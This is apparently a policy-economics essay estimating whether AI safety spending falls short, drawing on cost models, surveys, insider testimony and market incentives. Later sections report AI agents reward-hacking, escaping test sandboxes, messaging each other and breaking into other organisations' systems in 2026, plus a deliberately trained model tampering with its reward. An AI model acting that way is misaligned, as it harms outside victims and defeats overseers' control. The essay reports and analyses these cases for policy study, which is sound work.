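The low case sets the halving cost at $35 billion because the gap disappears at that value, not because it is an estimate. At that value, ten years of current effort would remove 96 percent of the removable risk, which seems optimistic. The high case comes to about 8 percent of GDP, which is slightly too high because the formula ignores that giving up each further dollar hurts more as people have less income left.

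In both the low and middle cases, the first dollar spent on safety prevents about $24 of loss. After ten years of current effort, another dollar would prevent $1 of loss in the low case and $21 in the middle one. Nobody could tell which case applies from a developer's safety share.

Society could also be spending too much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the 37 percent limit to companies' controls on AI agents and calls anything above it over-insuring. For the whole country, $7 billion a year exceeds that limit only if the ten-year risk is below about 1 in 9,000. But if the work achieves little, even a budget far below the limit is too large. Under Jones's assumption that halving the removable risk takes a year's GDP, the optimum at a 1 percent risk is zero, so current effort is $7 billion a year too high.

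### Effectiveness matters most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time to its value in the low or high case.

| Input changed | Gap with the low-case value | Gap with the high-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of halving the removable risk | $22 billion | $611 billion |
| Extinction risk | $55 billion | $387 billion |
| Value of a life | $195 billion | $246 billion |
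| Count of actual effort | $212 billion | $226 billion |

The cost of halving the risk has the largest effect on the gap. Doubling the risk or the value of a life makes one more halving worth buying, which adds $50 billion a year to the gap. As the cost of a halving rises, each one requires more spending but fewer are worth buying, so the gap grows until a halving costs about $4.3 trillion, then shrinks, and disappears at about $11.7 trillion. It also disappears if a halving costs only $6.5 billion, because current effort is then enough. Safety effort is too low at any cost between those two limits, and I think that wide range is the best argument that some gap exists, though it depends on the assumed 1 percent risk and on the shape of the curve.

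How much actual spending is counted barely changes the gap in dollars, but it greatly changes the ratio of optimal to actual spending. Using the forum post's $100 million would raise the middle estimate of the gap from $221 billion to $228 billion, and the ratio from 33 to about 2,300. Headlines about a factor of thousands therefore depend heavily on how little spending the writer counts.

The value placed on a life can matter more than the table suggests if the money has better uses. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post pointed out that some global health charities save a life for about $5,000, one two-thousandth of the $10 million figure for American lives. If a donor counts all eight billion people but values each life at that $5,000 cost, the first dollar of safety spending in the middle case prevents only 28 cents of loss, and the donor should give to the health charities instead.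 Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who use the $10 million figure. Safety work can therefore be worth a government's money but not a donor's, unless the donor also gives weight to future generations, as the commenter noted.

### Why the field couldn't absorb the money next year

At $250,000 a person, $221 billion would employ about 880,000 people. The field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, and many newcomers now finishing training programmes need supervision from experienced researchers, who are scarce.

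AI companies can increase spending on compute faster than they can increase spending on staff. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each raised safety's share of R&D compute from 6 percent to a third, they would together spend an extra $20 billion to $24 billion a year, assuming all three are the size of Anthropic. That is only about a tenth of the middle estimate of the gap, and without more researchers, much of the compute might go to weak experiments.

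Even the money already available is hard to spend. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026) writes that Coefficient Giving expects to direct about $1 billion to AI grants in 2026, but that each grantmaker it doesn't hire usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A new grantmaker there would probably distribute more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At those rates, distributing $221 billion would take between 2,200 and 7,400 new grantmakers. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* also reports that funders miss good opportunities because they lack staff.

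Some readers doubted that grantmakers are so scarce. In the comments on lukeprog's post, Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that there are about 50 grantmakers for 1,400 safety workers, or one for every 28, which he thought should be plenty. lukeprog replied that some groups want money from other funders, or could use more money but not well enough to beat the alternatives. He added that his team spends much of its time finding founders for projects that don't exist yet. Even if Alexander is right, his five organisations would absorb $50 million in total, so the field could take only a tiny fraction of the middle gap at once.

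If a charity pays for safety work that a developer would have done for commercial reasons, the developer may spend less on it, so total effort may rise by less than the grant. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that more ambitious research and policy advocacy do more to change how much safety work gets done.

A slow start matters more the sooner the danger comes. Suppose annual spending can at most double each year, from $7 billion now to $14 billion next year, until it reaches the middle-case optimum in the sixth year. Over ten years, society would spend about $1.6 trillion instead of $2.3 trillion and remove 89 percent of the removable risk instead of 96 percent. If the same danger arrived in five years, society would have spent only $434 billion and removed about 45 percent of the removable risk.

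## Do researchers and insiders think safety gets too little?

In a large 2023 survey, 70 percent of AI researchers said society should give AI safety research a higher priority. Since then, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies have called for ways to slow AI development, and a few have resigned or lost their jobs in disputes over safety. Other researchers and executives think the critics exaggerate. On balance, the testimony supports the view that safety effort is too low, but it is poor evidence of the size of the shortfall, because hardly anyone says how much more effort is needed or what society should give up for it.

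### How much is "more"?

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) emailed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of the 18,459 people they reached, 2,778 (15 percent) responded. They asked a random subset how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", and 70 percent of the 1,329 who answered chose "more" or "much more".

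The question defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its abilities. Its examples ranged from making models easier to interpret to policy research on how the public can benefit from AI. Some respondents also saw an example about reducing bias, but their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other respondents.

Support for more safety research predates ChatGPT. In a 2016 survey, 47 percent of researchers wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68 percent, but cautioned that the two surveys defined safety differently. Safety's share of papers at the main conferences more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, yet roughly the same proportion of researchers still wanted more. They may have thought the need had grown just as fast, or "more" may be an easy answer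 whatever the current level, in which case the surveys reveal little about how far safety effort falls short.

The answer also doesn't show how much more safety effort researchers wanted. A researcher who would raise safety spending by a tenth and one who would multiply it by 33, as the middle estimate in the last section implies, could both choose "more". They were judging the level of effort in October 2023, and safety's share of conference papers has since quadrupled, so some of them may already have the increase they wanted.

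The question also did not mention costs. Two other questions in the same survey involved more of a trade-off, and support for safety was weaker. More than half of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one.

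If the people who answered the two questions held similar views, at least 35 percent of researchers wanted more safety research but not slower progress. They would be rejecting slower progress even though it removes more risk than any other measure in Gan's race model.

The 85 percent who didn't respond could in principle reverse the result. If fewer than about 46 percent of them wanted more safety research, the people who did would be a minority of everyone contacted. Grace and her colleagues tried to avoid a skewed sample by describing the survey vaguely in the invitation and offering participants $50, which should have attracted people with no special interest in risk. In the journal version, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. These checks don't measure the opinions of people who didn't respond, but those opinions would have to differ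 from the respondents' by about 24 percentage points to reverse the result. That would be a large gap, so a majority of everyone contacted probably did want more safety research.

### Worried about what?

Surveys published in 2025 and 2026 measure how concerned respondents are about AI, rather than whether they think safety gets too little effort. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning training or experience, most of them conference authors, and 10 percent replied. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take the survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They also describe a survey of members of AAAI, the main American AI society.

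| Survey | Answers | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 111 | Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agree |
| Field | 111 | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% agree |
| Field | 111 | Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% agree |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 3,718 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% name existential risk |
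| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | How do AI's risks and benefits compare? | 9% say the risks are greater |
| AAAI members | 475 | Should an acceptable balance of risk and benefit come before the direct pursuit of AGI? | 77% say yes |

At least a fifth of Field's respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate those risks. So concern about a danger doesn't imply that society neglects it.

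O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the 3 percent figure corrects a safety field preoccupied with distant, speculative risks. They also criticise the 2023 survey for asking researchers to estimate the probability of extinction, which they say assumes that AI experts are good forecasters. Their own survey had a lower response rate than the 2023 one. They report 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but their analysis includes only 4.3 percent of the people invited.

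A person's greatest worry also isn't necessarily the most neglected one. Someone who sees fake news every day and puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent might well name fake news. Another 11 percent of respondents named malicious use and 4 percent named alignment and control, both of which safety effort covers. The answers are better evidence of which safety work researchers value than of whether total safety effort is too small. The same is true of *Expert Survey* (2025), in which 53 specialists rated 105 areas of safety research for importance and tractability.

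Opinions differ sharply by job. In Field's survey, respondents rated their agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and industry staff 3.6. Only about ten safety researchers answered, most from a single fellowship, so their average is uncertain, but the difference is large.

Field found that the respondents who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned, and concluded that safety researchers should explain their ideas better. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already think AI is dangerous have more reason to read about safety. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so neither group can dismiss the other as uninformed.

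One survey does cover a trade-off, though its respondents were national security experts rather than AI researchers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of them put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. Those who put it at that level would presumably accept the present course, so those who want a change may not be a majority. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, supported the survey.

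### From resignations to a joint statement

Employees know things that surveys of the wider field can't capture. Jan Leike had managed his OpenAI team's resources himself when he complained that it was short of compute, and Kahn's sources confirmed the shortage. When he resigned in May 2024, he also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's leaders responded to this broader charge by promising more safety work.

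A month later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked AI companies to let staff voice concerns about risk without retaliation and to stop using agreements that forbid criticism. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The letter didn't address safety budgets, but it gave outsiders a reason to suspect they were hearing only part of what insiders knew.

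Public criticism from inside Anthropic was rarer until Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

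Two Anthropic employees who stayed backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking for himself, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. He said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

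Hubinger and Marks might gain from larger safety budgets. That concern applies less to Coxon, whose job was training models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and any employee who owned shares could lose money by calling the company's technology deadly.

But none of the three complained mainly about money. Hubinger said that nobody yet has a method that works. If so, extra research spending might achieve a lot by finding one, or very little because nobody knows where to look. In the second case, the planner would spend less on research and rely more on delay.

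Nolan reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. A July 28 copy of the list, posted by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounts for 533 signatures, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. Nearly half of these signatures come from Anthropic, so they don't represent the industry's workforce.

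The signatories' jobs are more informative than their number. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. People in these positions can raise their own company's safety budget whenever they like. They asked instead for tools to slow everyone down, which suggests that they see competition as the obstacle, as in the race models. However, signing was easy, because asking for tools commits nobody to using them.

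### Insiders who disagree

According to Nolan, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend most of the time. If that is right, ordinary product development produces much of the safety a planner would want, and the budget for dedicated safety work understates the total safety effort. But Nolan adds that a stronger model can do more damage when it does go wrong, which matters a great deal for catastrophic risk.

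Both companies also hope that stronger models will work out how to make later ones safe. That would be a reason to leave some safety work until AI can do it more cheaply. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had recently made this argument, but he also called racing towards self-improving AI risky and said he favoured binding rules on the pace of development.

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) contrasts the views of two industry figures on whether companies can scale up AI safely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and now runs the AI Futures Project, doesn't believe they can. He says that OpenAI staff have since invited him to give talks, and that people at the companies keep asking themselves whether they should stop. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, thinks "human willpower" can find a way to scale the models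 safely, partly by making them open. Neither man works at a leading developer now, and both have a stake in the question. Kokotajlo's group campaigns for limits on AI development, and Palantir sells software built on AI.

There are more sceptics among academic researchers. In the 2023 survey, 55 percent of the 671 people who answered said that concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The question did not specify whose concerns it meant, so respondents may have been thinking of the general public rather than colleagues like Hubinger.

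Rohin Shah's account of his team at Google DeepMind suggests that an insider can also take the danger seriously but doubt that a bigger research budget would add much.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

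Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit the company had brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

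Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can break a rule about confidential information while doing useful safety work. OpenAI has not said publicly which information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't judge how serious the breach was. Agreeing in public that AI may need to slow down was probably not the offence in itself, since Pachocki signed the July statement as well as Wang.

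The dismissals reveal almost nothing about how much OpenAI spends on safety. But the researchers fear that the way OpenAI talked about the firings has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, complaints could become rarer even as concern inside the company grows, and evaluators would get less information about safety effort.

### Amodei's call to slow down, and METR's measurements

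In an essay on September 12, 2026, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He worried most about AI's growing ability to build its own successors, which he thought could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies, and named METR as a suitable one.

Less than two months later, METR published its findings on Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. METR used about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviews with employees. It confidently ruled out growth in training compute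 as the cause, and its best guess was that AI itself was speeding up the work.

The estimated speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about parts of the estimate, and Anthropic's redactions kept them from publishing more detailed figures.

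METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Mills reports that such ties make people distrust independent evaluators more widely. In this case, METR published something unwelcome to its host. It also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

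The findings don't prove that Amodei was insincere. Most of the year that METR measured came before his essay, and he asked the whole industry to slow down, not just Anthropic. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves far less than a common rule would. OpenAI is in a similar position. Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on August 28, shortly before Pachocki published his case for a slower pace.

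Executives can also profit from the restraint they recommend. A rule that slows every developer would protect the current leaders, including Anthropic, which was earning more than OpenAI by mid-2026. Warning that a company's AI may soon improve itself also makes the company look good to investors. So Amodei's essay is weak evidence of what a social planner would choose.

METR's estimate is more directly relevant to the gap than the essay is. If each step in capability takes half as long, safety researchers have half as many months to prepare for it. By Gan's equation for safety learning, a developer that uses 5 percent of its compute for safety would need to use 45 percent to learn as much in half the time. This new calculation assumes AI doesn't speed up safety research. If AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, the developer may not need to raise the share.

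### Facts count for more than forecasts

The number of resignations is a poor measure of how many employees are worried. A company with 5,000 staff would see five public resignations if 1 percent of them thought it neglected safety and a tenth of that group resigned, but also if half thought so and one in 500 of that group resigned. People who think their employer spends too much on safety have little reason to publish a letter about it, so the public record overrepresents those who think it spends too little.

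Reports from staff who stay can mislead too. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a survey of how the company's employees used its models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

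Insiders are more reliable when they describe events they were involved in. Kahn's sources and Leike knew whether managers had turned down the team's requests for chips, and their accounts agreed. Hubinger's 10 percent is a forecast of extinction, and working at Anthropic gives him no past cases to base it on. The best testimony therefore shows that a particular team got less than its company had promised. Whether society spends too little on safety depends on how effective extra safety work would be, and insiders disagree about that as much as anyone.

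Better survey questions would help. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, has been running an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about how their companies manage risk. Researchers could ask employees what fraction of their team's compute requests the company refused, how many planned tests it dropped to meet a release date, and what they would cut to pay for more safety work. The 2023 survey didn't include that last question.

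## Do customers, courts and reputation already make developers safe enough?

Customers, courts and reputation may make developers almost safe enough when it comes to mistakes that paying customers notice. They do less to protect people who never bought the product, and they give a developer little reason to account for the full damage of a catastrophe that exceeds what the company is worth. In 2026, models from several developers broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The two companies that described their response in most detail changed their practices within weeks, before any court ordered them to, but there is little sign that customers forced them to change.

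### Safety that sells

One argument for trusting the market is that customers reward developers for fixing some safety faults. For example, a developer can gain customers by fixing a coding assistant that falsely reports that it has finished a job. The same fix may also prevent much worse behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 practice environments where cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's public models faced the same hacking simulations, and none behaved as badly.

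Anthropic was already making such repairs before the break-ins became public, and a company has good commercial reasons to make them. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training because a model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features, partly because its Mythos model had become a likely target for well-resourced attackers.

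Business customers also shape what developers build. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new Anthropic system that automatically checks for misuse without retaining any of a customer's data. Tsoy's model, in which safer products win business from rivals, supports the argument that customers encourage safety.

Courts are supposed to deal with harms that customers don't notice or don't mind. Mills reports that President Trump and others who expect AI to be safe cite the civil or criminal liability companies would face for unsafe products. A California law signed in 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026).

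Owners also have a lot to lose. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares at valuations of several trillion dollars. But those valuations depend on speed as well as care, because investors expect each model to be better than the last.

### When cheating costs the owner money

Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, examines a more general version of the argument. An AI system that wastes its owner's resources costs the owner money, so prices might keep the waste in check. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that hand computing capacity to an AI agent, a system that acts on its own. The agent puts an amount *a* into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to an unauthorised task such as gaming a performance test. It values both the firm's profit and its own test score:

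agent's payoff = *m* × profit + ψ × ln(1 + *b*/*b*₀)

The weight ψ sets how much the agent values the score, and *b*₀ sets how slowly the reward for further cheating tails off. Diversion also raises the chance *q* of a common loss, which hits all firms at once and leaves only a fraction ρ of their output. If *X* is total diversion and ξ is the sensitivity of the risk to it, then

*q* = 1 − *e*^(−ξ*X*)

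*m* = 1 − (1 − ρ) × *q*

so *m* is the share of income that people can expect to keep.

Prices restrain the agents indirectly. When agents everywhere neglect useful work, firms need fewer employees to work alongside them, and wages fall. This makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so the agents have a reason to do more of it. The common loss works against this restraint because it would cut profits but not test scores. The more likely the loss is, the more attractive cheating becomes relative to useful work.

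Pinter's central condition compares the two effects:

Γ = sensitivity / [(1 − γ)/*a* + 1/(*b*₀ + *b*)] < 1

The sensitivity is the proportional fall in *m* when agents divert one more unit of capacity, and γ is the percentage by which output rises when useful AI work rises by 1 percent. Each extra unit of diversion raises the risk, which leads to Γ further units of diversion. These successive rounds shrink toward zero if Γ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

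In one of Pinter's examples, the common loss destroys 99 percent of output, and the same economy can settle into very different states. The figures below the first row are new calculations from his formulas.

| | Low diversion | Middle | High diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Output before any loss, relative to no diversion | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| Chance of the common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
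| Γ | 0.58 | 1.37 | 0.38 |

The agents have the same goals and capacity in every column, and only the amount of diversion they expect from one another changes. The middle state is unstable because small errors in those expectations grow. Even in the best state, where prices keep diversion down to 3 percent, the economy has a 14 percent risk of near-total ruin.

Human owners decide how much capacity to install, pay for it and receive the profits. They take the common loss into account when they value those profits, but each owner treats the probability of the loss as fixed because one small firm barely changes it. A greater risk also doesn't directly make owners less willing to invest. People in the model value a dollar more after a disaster, which exactly offsets the smaller dividends, so a claim on a given profit has the same price however likely the loss is.

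Owners therefore buy too much AI. Pinter proves that if agents divert some capacity and Γ is below 1, people would be better off if all firms together cut capacity slightly. In a numerical example, the last unit of capacity costs 0.200 and is worth 0.200 to its owner, but only 0.141 to society. The best level of capacity in this example is 14 percent below what firms install.

It is less clear that owners buy too little safety. In Pinter's model, they can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating harder. When every firm verifies more, useful work expands and wages rise, which weakens the agents' reason to do useful work. Firms would buy slightly too much verification without the common risk, and might buy too much or too little with it. But moving a little money from capacity to verification would help, so the clearest market failure in the model is that firms spend too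 much on AI capacity relative to safety.

The size of the problem is a guess, based on plausible inputs that Pinter requested from four chatbots, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1 to 7 percent of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss is 0.1 to 1.3 percent. Multiplying that chance by the size of each loss gives an expected loss of 0.01 to 0.24 percent of income. The risk feedback adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. However, the low diversion is largely an input the chatbots supplied, and in two of the 36 scenarios they proposed, the chance of a loss is about 68 and 83 percent.

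The conclusion that owners buy too much AI can also reverse when there are two industries. More AI in one industry can make the other's product scarcer and more expensive, which draws the second industry's agents back to useful work. In Pinter's example, a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare if it applies to one industry but lowers welfare if it applies to the other.

### A company can lose only what it is worth

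The firms in Pinter's model are too small to affect the common risk, and nobody can sue them. A leading AI developer might cause a catastrophe by itself, and its shareholders would then lose money too. But they can't lose more than the value of their shares, however large the damage.

The next table is a new calculation that assumes a developer worth $2 trillion and counts each death as a $10 million loss. The last column uses the first section's formula to convert the developer's share of a loss into how many more times a planner would halve the risk than the developer does.

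| Harm | Loss | Share the developer bears | Halvings left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty work that a customer notices and won't pay for | any | about 100% | 0 |
| Damage to outsiders, if they recover half of it | $100 million | 50% | 1 |
| One million deaths | $10 trillion | at most 20% | 2.3 |
| The death of every American | $3,400 trillion | at most 0.06% | 10.7 |

Victims would collect far less than $2 trillion, because most of a developer's value is expected future profit, which would vanish after a catastrophe. The owners would still lose that value, so the prospect can deter them even if no court ever collects it. Developers therefore have more reason to invest in safety as they grow. The developer in the first section had only $10 billion to lose. One with $2 trillion at stake, 200 times as much, would carry out 7.6 more halvings for any loss above $2 trillion.

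Self-interest still justifies only a small budget for preventing catastrophe. If the owners have a 1 percent chance of losing the whole $2 trillion over ten years, their expected loss is $20 billion. Under the 37 percent limit from computer security, they should spend at most $7.4 billion over the decade, or $740 million a year. The middle estimate of the social optimum at the same risk was $228 billion a year.

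Anthropic's safety compute alone, at an estimated $1.4 billion a year or more, would come to at least $14 billion over ten years. If the company's value and its view of the risk are close to these figures, the fear of losing everything can't explain its spending. The company may be guarding against ordinary failures that upset customers, or it may care about other people's losses. The first motive fits the argument that the market makes developers safe enough, but the second is a reason to doubt that a less scrupulous competitor would spend as much.

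### What the 2026 break-ins cost

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that were supposed to work separately left each other messages, got onto the internet and looked for answers on other companies' servers. Many already had the right answer but kept going because they wrongly believed the grader also checked their method. Pinter cites the episode as a case of AI agents harming firms other than the one that owns them.

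OpenAI had protected its customers better than it protected outsiders. It later found that using the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in this test. It also had monitoring programs, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Measuring a model's hacking ability requires relaxing some safeguards, but OpenAI could have monitored the tests without spoiling the measurement. If customers were the main source of pressure, one would expect protection to be stronger in the product than in the laboratory, as it was here.

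*Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three break-ins by its AI models, two of which the victims had not noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. *'A concern to all'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Meta also disclosed a hack by its AI. Victims who don't know about a break-in can't sue or complain, so courts and reputation have no effect until someone discovers it.

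The commercial damage seems small so far. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) puts annualized revenue in September at over $40 billion for OpenAI and reportedly over $65 billion for Anthropic. Second-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was about $27 billion and $46 billion, respectively. The two measures aren't identical, and sales might have grown even faster without the break-ins, but customers did not leave in large numbers.

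The scare may even help sales. Dotan and colleagues expect defence against hackers to become a major business for both companies. OpenAI's agents had taken over part of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Modal's co-founder, Erik Bernhardsson, told Dotan and colleagues that his firm already uses AI models to replace some of its outside security consultants. If a dangerous product increases demand for protection and its maker also sells that protection, the maker may gain more from being known for powerful models than from being known for care.

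The legal consequences came later and remain uncertain. In August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details and Alabama's issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reports. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest group, sued OpenAI for "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". The group is not one of the companies that OpenAI's agents broke into, but it says that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources. Lotz reports that it wants a court order restricting how OpenAI develops its models, so a victory could change the company's conduct without making it pay for the damage. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

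By then both companies had made their main changes, which delayed research. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning. Anthropic paused its hacking tests and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its training on unreleased models. It also built a program that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, and it asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default and to check that each task can be solved.

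Staff and other companies prompted these changes. A team at OpenAI saw disallowed internet access in late May, but the warning did not reach the people who handled a related security incident in July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, three days before a security alert at OpenAI led OpenAI to investigate. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. Fear of regulation or scandal may still have made both companies act faster, since the attorneys general were asking questions while OpenAI was preparing its report.

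Anthropic says that much work remains and admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Customers and investors know less about a model than its developer, so they can't reward a safer model until the difference in safety becomes visible.

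## Could more safety effort do more harm than good?

More safety effort would do harm if it delayed AI and the delay caused more deaths than the caution prevented, or if safety research helped developers build dangerous systems sooner. It would be wasteful if the money achieved little. Most writers who make these arguments object to delaying AI, not to spending far more on safety research, and a government could do either without the other.

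### Trading extinction risk for longer lives

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long a planner should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. In the 2023 working paper, the planner keeps using it until

value of a year of life = growth rate / annual risk of extinction

The left side, the value of a year of life as a multiple of annual consumption, is currently about 6 in the United States. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, the right side is 10, so the planner starts, and stops once people are rich enough for the left side to reach 10. With a risk aversion of 1, that takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, extra wealth soon adds little, so the planner stops after 4.5 years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the right side is 5 and the planner never starts.

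AI might also cure diseases. In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time extinction risk, after which growth rises from 2 to 10 percent a year. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept. The row for 1.5 is a new calculation from his formula, using the value that *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* describes as closest to measured behaviour.

| Risk aversion | Death rate stays at 1% a year | AI halves the death rate |
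|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones's planner discounts future years by 1 percent for time and 1 percent for deaths, so a steady stream of life-years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. The planner would accept up to a 25 percent chance of losing everything for that gain, even if AI made nobody richer.

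But these limits apply to a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Jones notes that he leaves out safety investment, and that it may be best to wait until the risk can't be lowered further. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) adds safety progress to the model and, after a correction in August 2025, finds that pausing is sometimes the best choice. A planner who would accept a 29 percent risk would still prefer a 10 percent risk, and each percentage point of reduction is worth more if AI could extend more lives. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights, in *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise* (2024), that "any investments in reducing that risk are really valuable."

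### How long should the patient wait?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a stronger case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He counts only people alive today, who have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching it immediately would therefore raise average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent.

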